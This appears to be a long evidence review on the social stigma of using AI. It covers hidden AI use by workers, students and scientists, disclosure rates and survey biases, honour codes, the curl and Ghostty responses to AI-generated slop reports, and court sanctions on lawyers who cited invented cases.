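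Pride can also lead people to hide their AI use. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 professionals who used generative AI at least once a week. They excluded anyone whose employer banned it, so a ban cannot explain the findings. Some interviewees saw removing the signs of AI as proof of expertise, because recognising and fixing what sounds generic takes knowledge of the field.

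People who hide their AI use this way can also end up using it more carefully. A lawyer who rewrites a chatbot's draft until it reads like her own work has at least read it closely, and may catch an error. But an invented precedent can sound natural, and tools such as Humanizer let people remove the signs of AI writing without reading the draft.

Some workers also hide that they don't use AI. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), 26 per cent of 918 employed adults said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Lichtenberg reports that 28 per cent of Gen Z workers exaggerated their AI use to some people, a sign that some workplaces reward it.

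### Does stigma put some workers off AI altogether?

There are hints that stigma deters some young workers from using AI, as well as leading people to hide their use. *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills* (Lin, 2026) describes a November survey of more than 1,800 US office workers by the consultancy Seramount, in which 58 per cent of Gen Z employees used AI in their jobs, compared with 63 per cent of millennials and 67 per cent of Gen X. Young people usually take up new technology first, so something may be holding them back, and Lin suggests that their fear of stigma has some basis.

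But they may have other reasons. Omni Calculator found that 48 per cent of Gen Z workers distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 29 per cent of Gen X. They may also be using AI without admitting it in the survey. A year earlier, WalkMe had reported that 89 per cent of Gen Z workers used AI at work, which is hard to reconcile with Seramount's 58 per cent unless the samples or questions differed greatly.

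### How much AI use do scientists disclose?

Researchers can check published papers for signs of AI use without relying on scientists to report it. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), He and Bu of Peking University compared how often scientists seemed to use AI for writing with how often they disclosed it.

He and Bu first collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals. About 70 per cent had one, and nearly all of these allowed authors to use AI for writing if they disclosed it. Only 27 journals banned it. The researchers then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or about 0.1 per cent. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025.

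He and Bu estimated actual use from the adjectives in the abstracts. AI models use some adjectives much more often than scientists did before ChatGPT. Suppose human abstracts use "pivotal" 2 times in every 10,000 adjectives and AI abstracts use it 42 times. If this month's abstracts use it 10 times, the best estimate is that AI accounts for (10 − 2) ÷ (42 − 2), or 20 per cent of them. Their method, maximum likelihood estimation, considers all the adjectives at once and finds the AI share that makes the observed mix of adjectives most probable.

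The estimate for early 2025 implies that AI was used in roughly 17 per cent of papers, about 40 times the share that disclosed using it.

Three other methods gave similar results. One counted 110 words typical of AI, another looked for words that had become unexpectedly common since 2022, and the third ran a sample of abstracts through the detector ZeroGPT. The first two correlated very closely with the main estimate (0.94 and 0.98) and the detector less closely (0.66). But the two word-counting methods share the main method's weaknesses, so their close agreement with it is weaker support than it seems. If scientists pick up words typical of AI from reading each other's papers, the main method and both word-counting methods will count some human writing as AI.

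A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) objected that the suspected authors may not have used AI. That is possible for any single paper, since the method estimates the share of AI users in a group but cannot identify them individually. It is much less plausible for the group as a whole, because the number of AI-typical words per paper stayed at about 15 from 2020 to 2022 and had passed 30 by 2025. A formulaic style or a non-native author could explain a high count, but not the doubling after ChatGPT's release.

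Word counts can also miss AI use. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that "delve" became less common after people learned to associate it with ChatGPT. As writers get better at removing such words, estimates based on vocabulary will miss more AI use.

But the ratio of 40 to 1 probably overstates secrecy. He and Bu looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, so they would have missed an author who told the editor in a cover letter or ticked a box on the submission form. They also could not tell whether AI had drafted a paper or only corrected its English. AI use grew fastest in countries where English is not the main language, so much of it may have been correction, which some authors may not think they need to declare.

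He and Bu suggested several possible reasons for the low disclosure rate. Authors might worry about harsher reviews or damage to their reputation, but many might also not know the rules or be unsure which uses count. He and Bu tested none of these explanations, though Times Higher Education's headline blamed fear of stigma. They declared "extensive use" of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in their own research, and the leading journal PNAS still published it, so disclosure does not always prevent success.

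The study is better evidence about disclosure rules than about stigma. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one. The policies were often recent, and publication takes months, so they may have had more effect since. But the sketch gives a reason to expect little from them, because requiring disclosure increases the penalty for deceit, and an author faces that penalty only if someone can prove the deceit.

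### What does hiding cost?

The most familiar argument against stigma is that secrecy lets mistakes go unchecked. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of AI. These figures again include people who did so rarely. But the report does not compare people who hid their use with people who were open about it, so it cannot show that hiding made mistakes more likely or harder to catch.

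Colleagues who know that AI was used may still look harder for its mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting errors in a report, telling half of the reviewers that AI had helped write it, and comparing how many errors each group caught.

There is more direct evidence about the data employees share with AI tools. The security firm Cyberhaven tracks the movement of data across hundreds of companies, so its figures do not depend on what employees admit. It found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts and that almost 40 per cent of AI interactions involved sensitive data. In PagerDuty's survey, 34 per cent of office workers had entered customer information into public AI tools, and 31 per cent had entered confidential company documents or strategies. James Longster, a technology lawyer, warns in Claims Journal that the consumer versions of these tools will generally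 use such data for training. None of these figures measures how often the information reached anyone who misused it.

Stigma may have little to do with this problem. An employee can paste a customer list into a public chatbot in front of colleagues who all do the same. The problem comes from using unapproved tools, which people do because their employer has banned AI or offers nothing as good. In PagerDuty's survey, 44 per cent had used AI to get around the limits of their company's approved tools.

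Bans do not seem to stop hidden AI use. Melbourne and KPMG found that 67 per cent of employees whose organisation banned generative AI had uploaded company information or copyrighted material to public tools, compared with 33 per cent in organisations with no policy. Bans may have driven some people to personal accounts. Gloucestershire Police, for example, dismissed a worker who used them to get around blocked sites. The comparison shows that bans often fail, but it does not show that they cause leaks, because organisations may ban AI after employees have already been careless with data. Only 6 per cent of employees reported a ban.

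The loss of shared methods is harder to measure. Xia and colleagues found that people learned to use AI partly from coworkers, and that hiding the signs of AI gave them fewer chances to do so. Nineteen interviews can show how this happens but not how much knowledge an organisation loses. The loss could be substantial where workers have no one else to teach them, and half of the AI users in Deloitte's survey had received no formal guidance or training.

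Secrecy could also make overreliance worse. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, AI literacy (how well people understood AI and could use it) was the strongest predictor of whether they evaluated its output critically. If colleagues who know how to catch a chatbot's mistakes don't share their methods, beginners will take longer to learn them. Each step is plausible, but no one has yet tested the whole chain from secrecy to poorer judgment.

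Secrecy can also cause what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most people in a group misjudge what the others do or think. If 12 people in an office of 20 use AI and eight of them hide it, only four users are visible. Each of the eight may conclude that AI use is rare and that admitting it would be risky. Their silence then makes AI use look rare to everyone else.

Some bosses have misjudged how much their staff use AI and why staff hide it. Xia and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey analysis in which senior executives significantly underestimated their employees' AI use. BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* reports that 47 per cent of employers in the Slingshot survey thought employees hid AI use out of fear for their jobs, but only 24 per cent of employees gave that reason. That workers also underestimate how many of their colleagues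 use AI, or overestimate how many disapprove, is still an assumption.

Double standards could help sustain such beliefs. In a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults by the AI company Use.AI, 46 per cent said they would not reveal AI's part in work under their own name, while 54 per cent said other people should, according to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*. The question was hypothetical, and the two groups need not overlap. But someone in both groups helps enforce a disclosure norm that they privately break, and colleagues who hear only their public view have one more reason to keep quiet.

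## Does shame reduce students' dependence on AI?

Students can hide their use of a chatbot as easily as office workers can, but they may lose more by relying on it. An employer mainly wants a good report, but a teacher sets an essay so that the student learns by writing it. If shame got students to do more of this work themselves, it might be worth some discomfort and even some lost marks.

### Ashamed, but still using AI

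*Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 computing undergraduates from four American research universities. Other undergraduates were trained to conduct the interviews, because students might have been less candid with a lecturer. They asked how comfortable students felt telling different people about their AI use and what had happened when someone saw them using it, but avoided asking about shame directly.

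A large majority of the students said they hid their AI use from classmates and teachers. One closed the ChatGPT tab as soon as she had her answer, another switched tabs when his professor walked behind him, and a third turned her screen brightness "way down". Eight were willing to talk about it with close friends or people who already used AI openly.

Some students expected scorn because they felt it for others. The student who closed the tab said she quietly judged classmates she saw using ChatGPT, so she would not want to use it in front of strangers. When another student's teacher used AI to come up with ideas, "all the students would shame him", and the student then felt nervous about mentioning AI in that class.

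Shame did not reliably stop the students Hamilton and colleagues interviewed from using AI. Several said they had resolved to give it up but went back to it when the next assignment was due. One said the shame and guilt lasted "maybe a couple of days", until there was too much other work to think about. Some compared their use to an addiction, a word the interviewers had not brought up. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame and guilt affected how openly students used AI more than how much they used it.

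Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is. All 19 students still used AI, most of them every day, so the study could not include anyone who had given it up because of shame. We also do not know how much these students would have used AI if they had felt no shame. Heavy use may also have caused the shame rather than continued despite it.

Other interviews had mixed results. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), 7 of 17 students brought up shame or stigma without being asked. One described a seminar whose members avoided ChatGPT in class, although it was allowed, and then used it at home where nobody was watching. But in *The New Calculator?* (2025), 13 of 26 students said they talked openly about AI with each other, and only 4 were reluctant to. Of the 11 educators in that study, 7 kept quiet about AI because they worried about what colleagues would think.

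### Why do students plan to hide it?

Du and He (2026) surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students for *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention*. They tested whether students who saw more stigma, more risk or less clarity in the rules were more afraid of negative judgment, and whether the more fearful students were more inclined to hide their AI use.

| Link | Path size |
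|---|---|
| Perceived stigma → fear of judgment | 0.29 |
| Perceived risk → fear of judgment | 0.34 |
| Unclear policy → fear of judgment | 0.18 |
| Fear of judgment → intention to hide AI use | 0.38 |
| Feeling safe to be open → intention to hide AI use | −0.22 |

These sizes are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers typically vary. If two students differ by one standard deviation in fear but are alike on the model's other predictors, the more fearful student's intention to hide is 0.38 standard deviations stronger on average. Multiplying 0.29 by 0.38 gives 0.11, the size of the link from stigma to hiding through fear. The same calculation gives 0.13 for risk and 0.07 for unclear policy.

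The link through stigma is modest, and the link through risk is slightly larger. Du and He defined risk to include academic penalties as well as damage to a student's reputation, so some of the link through risk is ordinary fear of punishment. Students felt safer being open about their AI use if they were confident in their AI skills, thought the rules were fair and had support from teachers and classmates.

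Everyone answered the survey once, so it cannot show whether fear of judgment came before the intention to hide AI use. Students who already plan to hide their use may become more afraid of judgment as a result. Du and He also measured intentions, which people do not always carry out, and their model leaves out how much students relied on AI. Their findings may help explain secrecy, but they cannot show whether stigma reduces dependence.

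The wording of a rule may affect how much stigma it creates. For *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected AI policies from 101 American universities and discussed their rules with 20 students and 20 faculty members. A rule that calls passing off AI text as your own "academic dishonesty" can lead students to hide their use for fear of scrutiny, while one that holds them accountable for inaccurate or biased content can encourage them to be open about it. Being accountable for the content also gives them a reason to check what the AI wrote.

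Requiring students to declare AI use does not ensure that they do. Times Higher Education reported that 74 per cent of students at King's Business School in London failed to make a required declaration. Shame may explain part of this, but some students may not know what to do. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that only 31 per cent of students at Middlebury College in Vermont knew how to cite AI properly.

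### How many students use AI without admitting it?

*Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2025) surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' AI use. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but the students' estimate for their peers was 90 per cent. The researchers attribute much of the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make us look good. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said the true figure was probably close to 90 per cent, though nobody could be sure without records of actual use.

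The researchers showed the results to other students and asked them to explain the gap. Many pointed to shame, saying that admitting to AI use was like admitting that you were "lazy" or could not do the coursework on your own. One thought that students feared expulsion. These answers show what students believe about their classmates, who may have had other reasons.

The two percentages may also measure different things. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 per cent is the share of students who believed that *the average student* used AI. If 60 of every 100 students used AI and everybody knew this, all 100 could truthfully say that the average student used it, and the survey would show a 40-point gap. The University of Chicago argues that the percentages should match because every student in the survey is also one of the peers. That would be true if the students had estimated what percentage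 of their peers used AI.

Imas also compared how often students said they used AI with how often they thought their peers did. They typically thought their peers used it four or five days a week, while the most common answer for themselves was zero or one. But the 40 per cent who said they never used AI presumably gave this answer, which could make it the most common even if most users used AI nearly every day.

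Students may also overestimate their peers' use because they often see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops. AI use at Chicago looked almost universal despite the stigma, whereas the previous section's office example was based on the assumption that hiding AI use would make it look rare.

Contractor and Reyes found a much smaller gap when they asked for percentages. Middlebury students estimated that 64.5 per cent of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62 per cent said they used it themselves at least a few times a month. Contractor and Reyes also describe a survey at Dartmouth College in which the gap depended on the task:

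| Use of AI at Dartmouth | Students who said they did it | Their estimate for peers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| Drafting essays | 17.0% | 63.4% |

We would expect this if students hid mainly the uses they were ashamed of, or if they thought too badly of each other. Either way, the belief puts pressure on students to use AI, since 39.9 per cent of the Dartmouth students felt they had to use it on assignments because so many of their peers did.

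A list experiment can estimate how common a hidden behaviour is without asking anyone to confess. Half of the participants see a list of, for example, four harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus "I have used AI to cheat". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent have cheated with AI. *Research*, an article in the academic cheating newsletter The Cheat Sheet, quotes a study of undergraduates in which this method gave an estimate of AI cheating almost three times as high as direct questions did.

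Contractor and Reyes cite a less dramatic result. Reiter and colleagues, who also used a method designed to reduce the bias, estimated that 16 per cent of university students had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so, while 69 per cent had used it for some kind of university work. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that such methods can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Students probably do underreport their AI use, but 30 percentage points is an uncertain estimate of how much.

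### Students who used AI less

The clearest example of peers reducing AI use comes from a college hockey team. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone's using it, but no one is allowed to talk about it*, interviewed 23 students at a large American university. One of them said that if players got caught using AI irresponsibly, the whole team would suffer, so many were "very careful using it or just didn't use it at all". If this account is right, pressure from teammates led some players to avoid AI and others to use it more carefully. But the players feared getting caught using AI irresponsibly and letting the team down, which is more specific than shame about using AI at all.

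In these interviews, peers more often led students to use AI than discouraged them from it. Students started using AI because their friends did, even when professors disapproved. One felt left behind in a study group when someone else worked faster with ChatGPT.

Some students refuse to use AI, and their example may influence others. Teaching Upside Down's *The Students Who Won’t Use AI* cites reporting in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* on students who treat AI use in class as "a character test". In St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey*, 28 per cent of students at the Minnesota college had not used generative AI during the school year. The share was 48 per cent in the humanities and 21 per cent in the natural sciences and mathematics. A stigma among humanities students could explain the difference, but so could a love of writing or a belief that AI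 is less useful for their work.

Students in the United States have become more worried about AI while using it more. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes a survey of over 1,200 students by the research organisation RAND in December 2025. The share using AI for homework had risen from 48 to 62 per cent within months, and the share who thought using it for schoolwork harmed critical thinking had risen from 54 to 67 per cent since February. These worries did not stop use from growing, though it might have grown faster without them.

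Students say that a formal ban would have a much larger effect. At Middlebury, 52.5 per cent said they would be likely to use AI if there were no restrictions, 40.9 per cent if they had to cite it and 13.3 per cent if it were banned. But the policies were hypothetical, and students who underreport their AI use may also overstate how closely they would follow the rules.

### Can students police each other?

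An honour code relies on students' consciences and on their willingness to report each other. Under the code Princeton adopted in 1893, students took exams unsupervised. In May 2026 the faculty voted to bring in supervisors, as Bonette reports in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (2026). The reasons given in the proposal were that AI had made cheating easier and that small devices had made it harder for other students to notice.

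In a 2025 survey, 44.6 per cent of Princeton seniors knew of honour code violations, not necessarily involving AI, that they had chosen not to report, according to WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*. The College Fix, a news site about higher education, adds that many of those who did report a classmate did so anonymously because they feared others would shame them on social media or publish their personal details. The threat of shame therefore protected students who cheated from being reported.

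In April, Stanford, which had also expected students to report each other, voted to allow supervised exams. According to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who co-chaired the group that studied the change, said the old expectations had placed an "unsustainable moral burden" on students. Students had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers.

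Appeals to honour have had mixed results in experiments on cheating in general, rather than cheating with AI. In *Do academic honesty statements work?*, Alm, Button and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some students an honesty statement with their exam and found no significant difference in exam results, their indirect measure of cheating. Zhao and colleagues tested written reminders in real exams with more than 1,500 students, according to the University of Toronto's education institute, OISE, and the newsletter Bemusings reports that the reminders reduced cheating. In *Measuring and Maximizing the Effectiveness of Honor Codes in Online Courses*, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues compared an honour code with a stern warning in a course of 409 students. The warning significantly reduced cheating, while the honour code had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

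### Does guilt work better than shame?

Hamilton and colleagues draw on the theory that guilt about an act leads people to repair it, while shame about themselves leads them to hide. A student who feels guilty about copying a solution can work through the problem again, but one who feels like a fraud has no particular mistake to correct and may just try to avoid being seen.

If the theory is right, a teacher should object to a specific use of AI and avoid calling students lazy. But the evidence from students doesn't separate guilt from shame so neatly. One of Hamilton's students felt guilty about using AI when a classmate complained of doing badly, but kept quiet. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), a study of students in a design course, some hid their AI use because they felt guilty about not managing an assignment alone.

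There is weak evidence that guilt can be constructive. In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg*, Aal, Aal and colleagues (2025) describe how their guilt about using AI gave way to more skilled and open use over about a year. They were academics studying themselves, and one remained deeply uncomfortable with using AI at work. Students facing a deadline have less opportunity to turn guilt into skill. Many of Fu's students had rules for themselves, such as thinking of ideas before consulting AI, but they often broke them when deadlines were close. One described asking ChatGPT to write the code for a homework assignment ten minutes before it was due.

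Guilt may also affect the wrong people. Marshall's *Shame and fear won't fix students' AI use* discusses British focus groups and an Australian study that surveyed 8,021 students. In the British focus groups, the students who suffered most were those trying hardest to follow unclear rules, not the heaviest users. Some stayed up all night doing work by hand because nobody could tell them whether AI transcription was allowed. Others felt "awful" after using the writing assistant Grammarly. Students in the Australian study felt guilty even about uses their universities explicitly permitted.

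### What could shame do to learning?

None of these studies tested whether students who felt more shame learned more or less. Hamilton and colleagues did not ask for grades, because the question might have made students feel judged. Comparing the grades of AI users and non-users would not show whether shame affects learning. At Middlebury, students with below-median first-year grades used AI more often, but they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

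The effect of shame probably depends on which uses of AI it prevents. If it stopped students from asking for finished answers, they would probably learn more, since high-school students in Bastani and colleagues' trial did worse in an unaided exam after practising with unrestricted AI. But shame could do harm if it stopped students from asking for explanations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that AI access raised test scores and that students also wrote better essays without AI a week later. Their essays improved more if they had used AI to explain concepts. Yet one of Hamilton's students felt bad even when he only wanted an example problem, which is closer to asking for an explanation than to handing over the work.

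Shame can also keep students away from human help. Another of Hamilton's students used AI instead of going to her professor's office hours because she felt that he knew she was struggling. Hamilton and colleagues connect this with shame about AI, but the student's own words suggest that she was embarrassed about needing help, and that kind of shame increases reliance on AI. Route Fifty's *University students feel 'anxious, confused and distrustful' about AI in the classroom* (2025), based on focus groups with 95 students, quotes this explanation of a chatbot's appeal: "It's not going to judge you". Fortune describes a study in China in which many students learned to use AI out of guilt or shame rather than enjoyment.

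A student who is ashamed of both struggling and using AI has a reason to consult a chatbot secretly. Her teacher then sees correct homework and has no reason to offer help. Marshall reports that British students who felt a stronger sense of belonging were markedly less likely to use AI for assessments. They may have found it easier to ask other people for help, although students who are doing well may both feel that they belong and need AI less.

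Some of Fu's students wanted more in-person quizzes and exams, with AI allowed for homework. One said that low-stakes weekly quizzes encouraged students to use AI to prepare and to engage with the material. A student who had copied all her homework from a chatbot would do badly in such a quiz, while one who had used it as a tutor might do well. Neither would have to admit to using AI.

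## Has deliberate public ridicule reduced careless AI use?

Most of the scorn that students and office workers fear is private and unplanned. But some people who have to deal with others' AI output have deliberately tried to shame careless users in public. The best-documented examples come from volunteer software projects that received worthless AI-written reports and code, and from courts that named lawyers for citing nonexistent cases.

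### The case for ridicule

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in devices such as phones, cars and televisions. In early 2026 the project warned people who sent it "crap reports" about security that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public", according to CodeNote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, made a similar threat in January. *the driver not the car*, in the newsletter 1984commitlog, quotes his policy: "bad AI drivers will be banned and ridiculed in public".

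Both men were trying to save their teams' time. Hashimoto, writing as mitchellh (2026), argued in *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* that the effort of contributing used to keep most careless people away, and that AI had removed this barrier. A sender can now generate a report in seconds, but the recipients still have to find out whether it is true. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, which adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. When only one report in 20 was genuine, the team worked between 30 and 240 hours for each real vulnerability.

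Ridicule shifts some of that burden to the sender. It is free, immediate and needs no contract or law, which matters to volunteers who have no other power over strangers online. Public shame may also work where official controls have failed. Cummings (2023), in *Calling Officer Hester*, argues that bystanders' videos deter police misconduct because the public, not the police, controls the footage, though she concedes that the evidence is limited. But someone who reports a bug from a new account may not have a reputation or career at stake, as a police officer does.

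Ridicule can also target the companies that sell AI. In 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discuss why ridicule works to keep big technology companies' claims in check. They wrote *The AI Con*, a book about fighting the industry's hype, and host a podcast with the same aim. Their argument is mainly about exaggerated claims, so it does not by itself justify mocking a person who believed those claims.

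### What happened at curl

From 2019, curl paid outsiders for finding security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. They submitted reports through HackerOne, a platform for this purpose. In May 2025 the team received one that described a new kind of attack and included what looked like technical evidence. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, the function it mentioned did not exist and the evidence was fake, but Stenberg spent far too long on it.

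That month Stenberg began to ask every reporter whether they had used AI. In an announcement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, he warned that anyone who said yes could expect a stream of questions to prove their "actual intelligence", and that anyone who sent slop would be banned instantly. The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to AI use. Banned users could open new accounts. Stenberg also published a list of slop reports, which had 21 entries by July. In a talk that Brockmeier reported on, he said public shaming had worked to some degree but had not ended the reports.

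By early July 2025, about 20 per cent of that year's reports were AI slop and only about 5 per cent were genuine vulnerabilities. In slides from February 2026, Stenberg put slop at between 30 and 70 per cent of submissions, but said the exact rate was hard to assess. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and none described a real vulnerability. Stenberg stopped paying rewards on 1 February and moved the reports to GitHub.

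Three days later, Stenberg wrote that ending the rewards might not make much difference. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the flow had "dried out substantially" by the end of the month, although he suspected that some senders had not yet found the new address. GitHub was awkward to use, partly because the team could not publish invalid reports there, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

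In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report now involved AI.

| | First half of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | About 2 a week | 7 in one typical week |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15–16% |
| Role of AI | About 20% were obvious slop | Almost all used AI, with little slop |

The weekly figure for April comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The confirmation rate was back at its 2024 level, from before the flood. Many of the other reports were useful too, since about 43 per cent of all reports received earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Together, these figures suggest that nearly 60 per cent of reports identified something worth fixing.

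The improvement lasted. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl announced nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 22 for a single release in October 2026. People had not reduced their use of AI, but their work with it had become much better.

### Why did the slop stop?

Stenberg changed several things within a few weeks, and AI models improved at the same time, so curl's own figures are not enough to separate the causes. Comparisons with other projects help separate them.

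AI Beat's *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026) takes its title from a remark by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Speaking at a conference in March, he described the same change, from reports full of invented functions to reports of real bugs. When Stenberg ran an informal poll on social media asking whether other projects had noticed the trend, people from 27 of them, including Firefox and Python, said they had. Curl's threat covered only curl, and its rewards had never applied to the Linux kernel. If either had been the main cause, curl should have improved more than the other projects, or sooner.

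Better AI tools are therefore the most likely explanation. Kroah-Hartman was less sure, saying that either the tools had improved or more people had started using them for this purpose. But better tools would explain why both the number and the quality of reports rose. Ridicule and the loss of rewards should have discouraged reporting, yet by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, according to Willison (2026).

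Ending the rewards may have contributed. Stenberg (2026) writes in *My first 20,000 curl commits* that during 2025 curl received a flood of slop on HackerOne, where it paid for reports, but not in its ordinary bug reports and code contributions on GitHub. A sender who thinks a report has a 1 per cent chance of winning $500 can expect $5 from one that takes a minute to generate. But someone at Stenberg's talk said such reports had increased by 600 per cent at their project, which had never offered rewards.

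HackerOne's reputation system is a weaker explanation, because it was already running during the flood of reports. Users lost reputation when curl rejected their reports, but Stenberg thought only experienced users cared, since newcomers could start again under another name. Reputation might have mattered more after the rewards ended, if the people who stayed wanted recognition instead of money.

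That leaves little for ridicule to explain. Stenberg was already shaming senders in the summer of 2025, and the flood grew worse. Many senders also seemed to believe they were helping, and someone who expects thanks has no reason to fear mockery. Careless people may also never read a published threat. According to CodeNote, Linux creator Linus Torvalds made this point about AI policies in general, saying that such documents are "for good actors".

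Refusing reports had a much clearer effect. The new reports were accurate but so numerous that they exhausted curl's maintainers, who stopped accepting them for all of July 2026. Stenberg remembers only one arriving during that time, in his private email. However, refusing all reports also shut out careful reporters, so a project cannot do it for long.

### Ghostty drops the ridicule

Hashimoto called his January policy "an anti-idiot stance". He did not want people to stop using AI, and pointed out that Ghostty's own maintainers used it every day. Outsiders could submit AI-assisted code only for problems the project had already agreed to fix. They had to disclose that they had used AI, test the code and understand all of it. The maintainers exempted themselves because they had already shown good judgment, so the rules depended partly on a person's record.

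A later version of Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* replaced the threat of ridicule with a public "denouncement list". People on the list are blocked from contributing again, and other projects can consult it. In February, according to CodeNote, the project also began requiring newcomers to introduce themselves in their own words before submitting code, and automatically closing submissions from anyone not approved. The list still shames people, but because it also blocks them, it works even on those who feel no shame. One commenter quoted by 1984commitlog doubted that people who submit slop have enough perspective to be ashamed of it.

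Ghostty has not published figures showing whether bad contributions fell after any of these steps, but its earlier disclosure rule is more informative. Hashimoto started requiring people to disclose AI use in August 2025, and within weeks about half of all code submissions disclosed it, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. At curl, by contrast, people had stopped admitting AI use after three or four reports.

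One likely reason is that admitting AI use brought suspicion at curl, whereas at Ghostty it was an accepted part of contributing. The two groups also differed in that many of curl's reporters hoped for a reward, and nobody knows how many of Ghostty's contributors didn't disclose their AI use. Still, the contrast fits the earlier description of hidden use, in which people disclose AI use only if the penalty is small.

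Harsh treatment can also drive away people who would have improved. Hashimoto told SpecStory about a contributor who left the community after getting harsh feedback on poor work. He regretted it, and thought he would have been more patient ten years earlier, when he got a bad contribution every six months rather than every other week. He distinguishes "good-intention slop" from the work of people who make no attempt to understand what they submit, but a reader who sees only the code may not be able to tell them apart. His policy offers to help beginners who put the AI aside, but a beginner who has been mocked might not accept.

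### Lawyers named for invented citations

Lawyers should be much easier to shame. They practise under their own names, their living depends on their reputation, and opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited against them.

In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge also made them write to the six judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The story spread widely, and Willison hoped at the time that it would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but two years later Willison (2025) called this hope naive. By then the French lawyer Damien Charlotin had collected 116 similar cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

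Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and excludes mere allegations. The list grew from 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) to 2,184 by 10 October (Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, 2026), or about five cases a day.

Of the October total, 1,492 cases came from American courts. About 885 of these involved people representing themselves, who have no professional name to lose, and about 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill also counts the American decisions involving lawyers by year:

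| Year | American decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, more than twice as many as 2025. Publicity has not stopped the problem, but it may have slowed it. If lawyers wrote three times as many briefs with AI in 2026 as in 2025, the risk per brief would have fallen by about a quarter. Judges and opponents may also have become better at spotting fake citations, which would raise the count even if lawyers had become more careful. A fairer test would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves, since both can use the same chatbots but only lawyers risk their professional standing. If naming works, the lawyers' share of the cases should fall over time.

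Some judges have concluded that embarrassment is not enough to deter careless AI use. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal court in Alabama said in July 2025 that reprimands and modest fines had failed to deter lawyers. It publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, which can discipline them. Other courts have made the publicity more painful. In a Vermont example listed by Charlotin, the court ordered a lawyer to file its decision in every case the lawyer had pending in the state's superior courts.

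Even being named does not always prevent further errors. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado court sanctioned a lawyer in July 2025 over a filing with nearly 30 defective citations, then fined him and his firm again in May 2026 for another wrong citation. He blamed human error the second time, but the judge was sceptical. Charlotin said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such an error, but that some still win because they were right on the merits.

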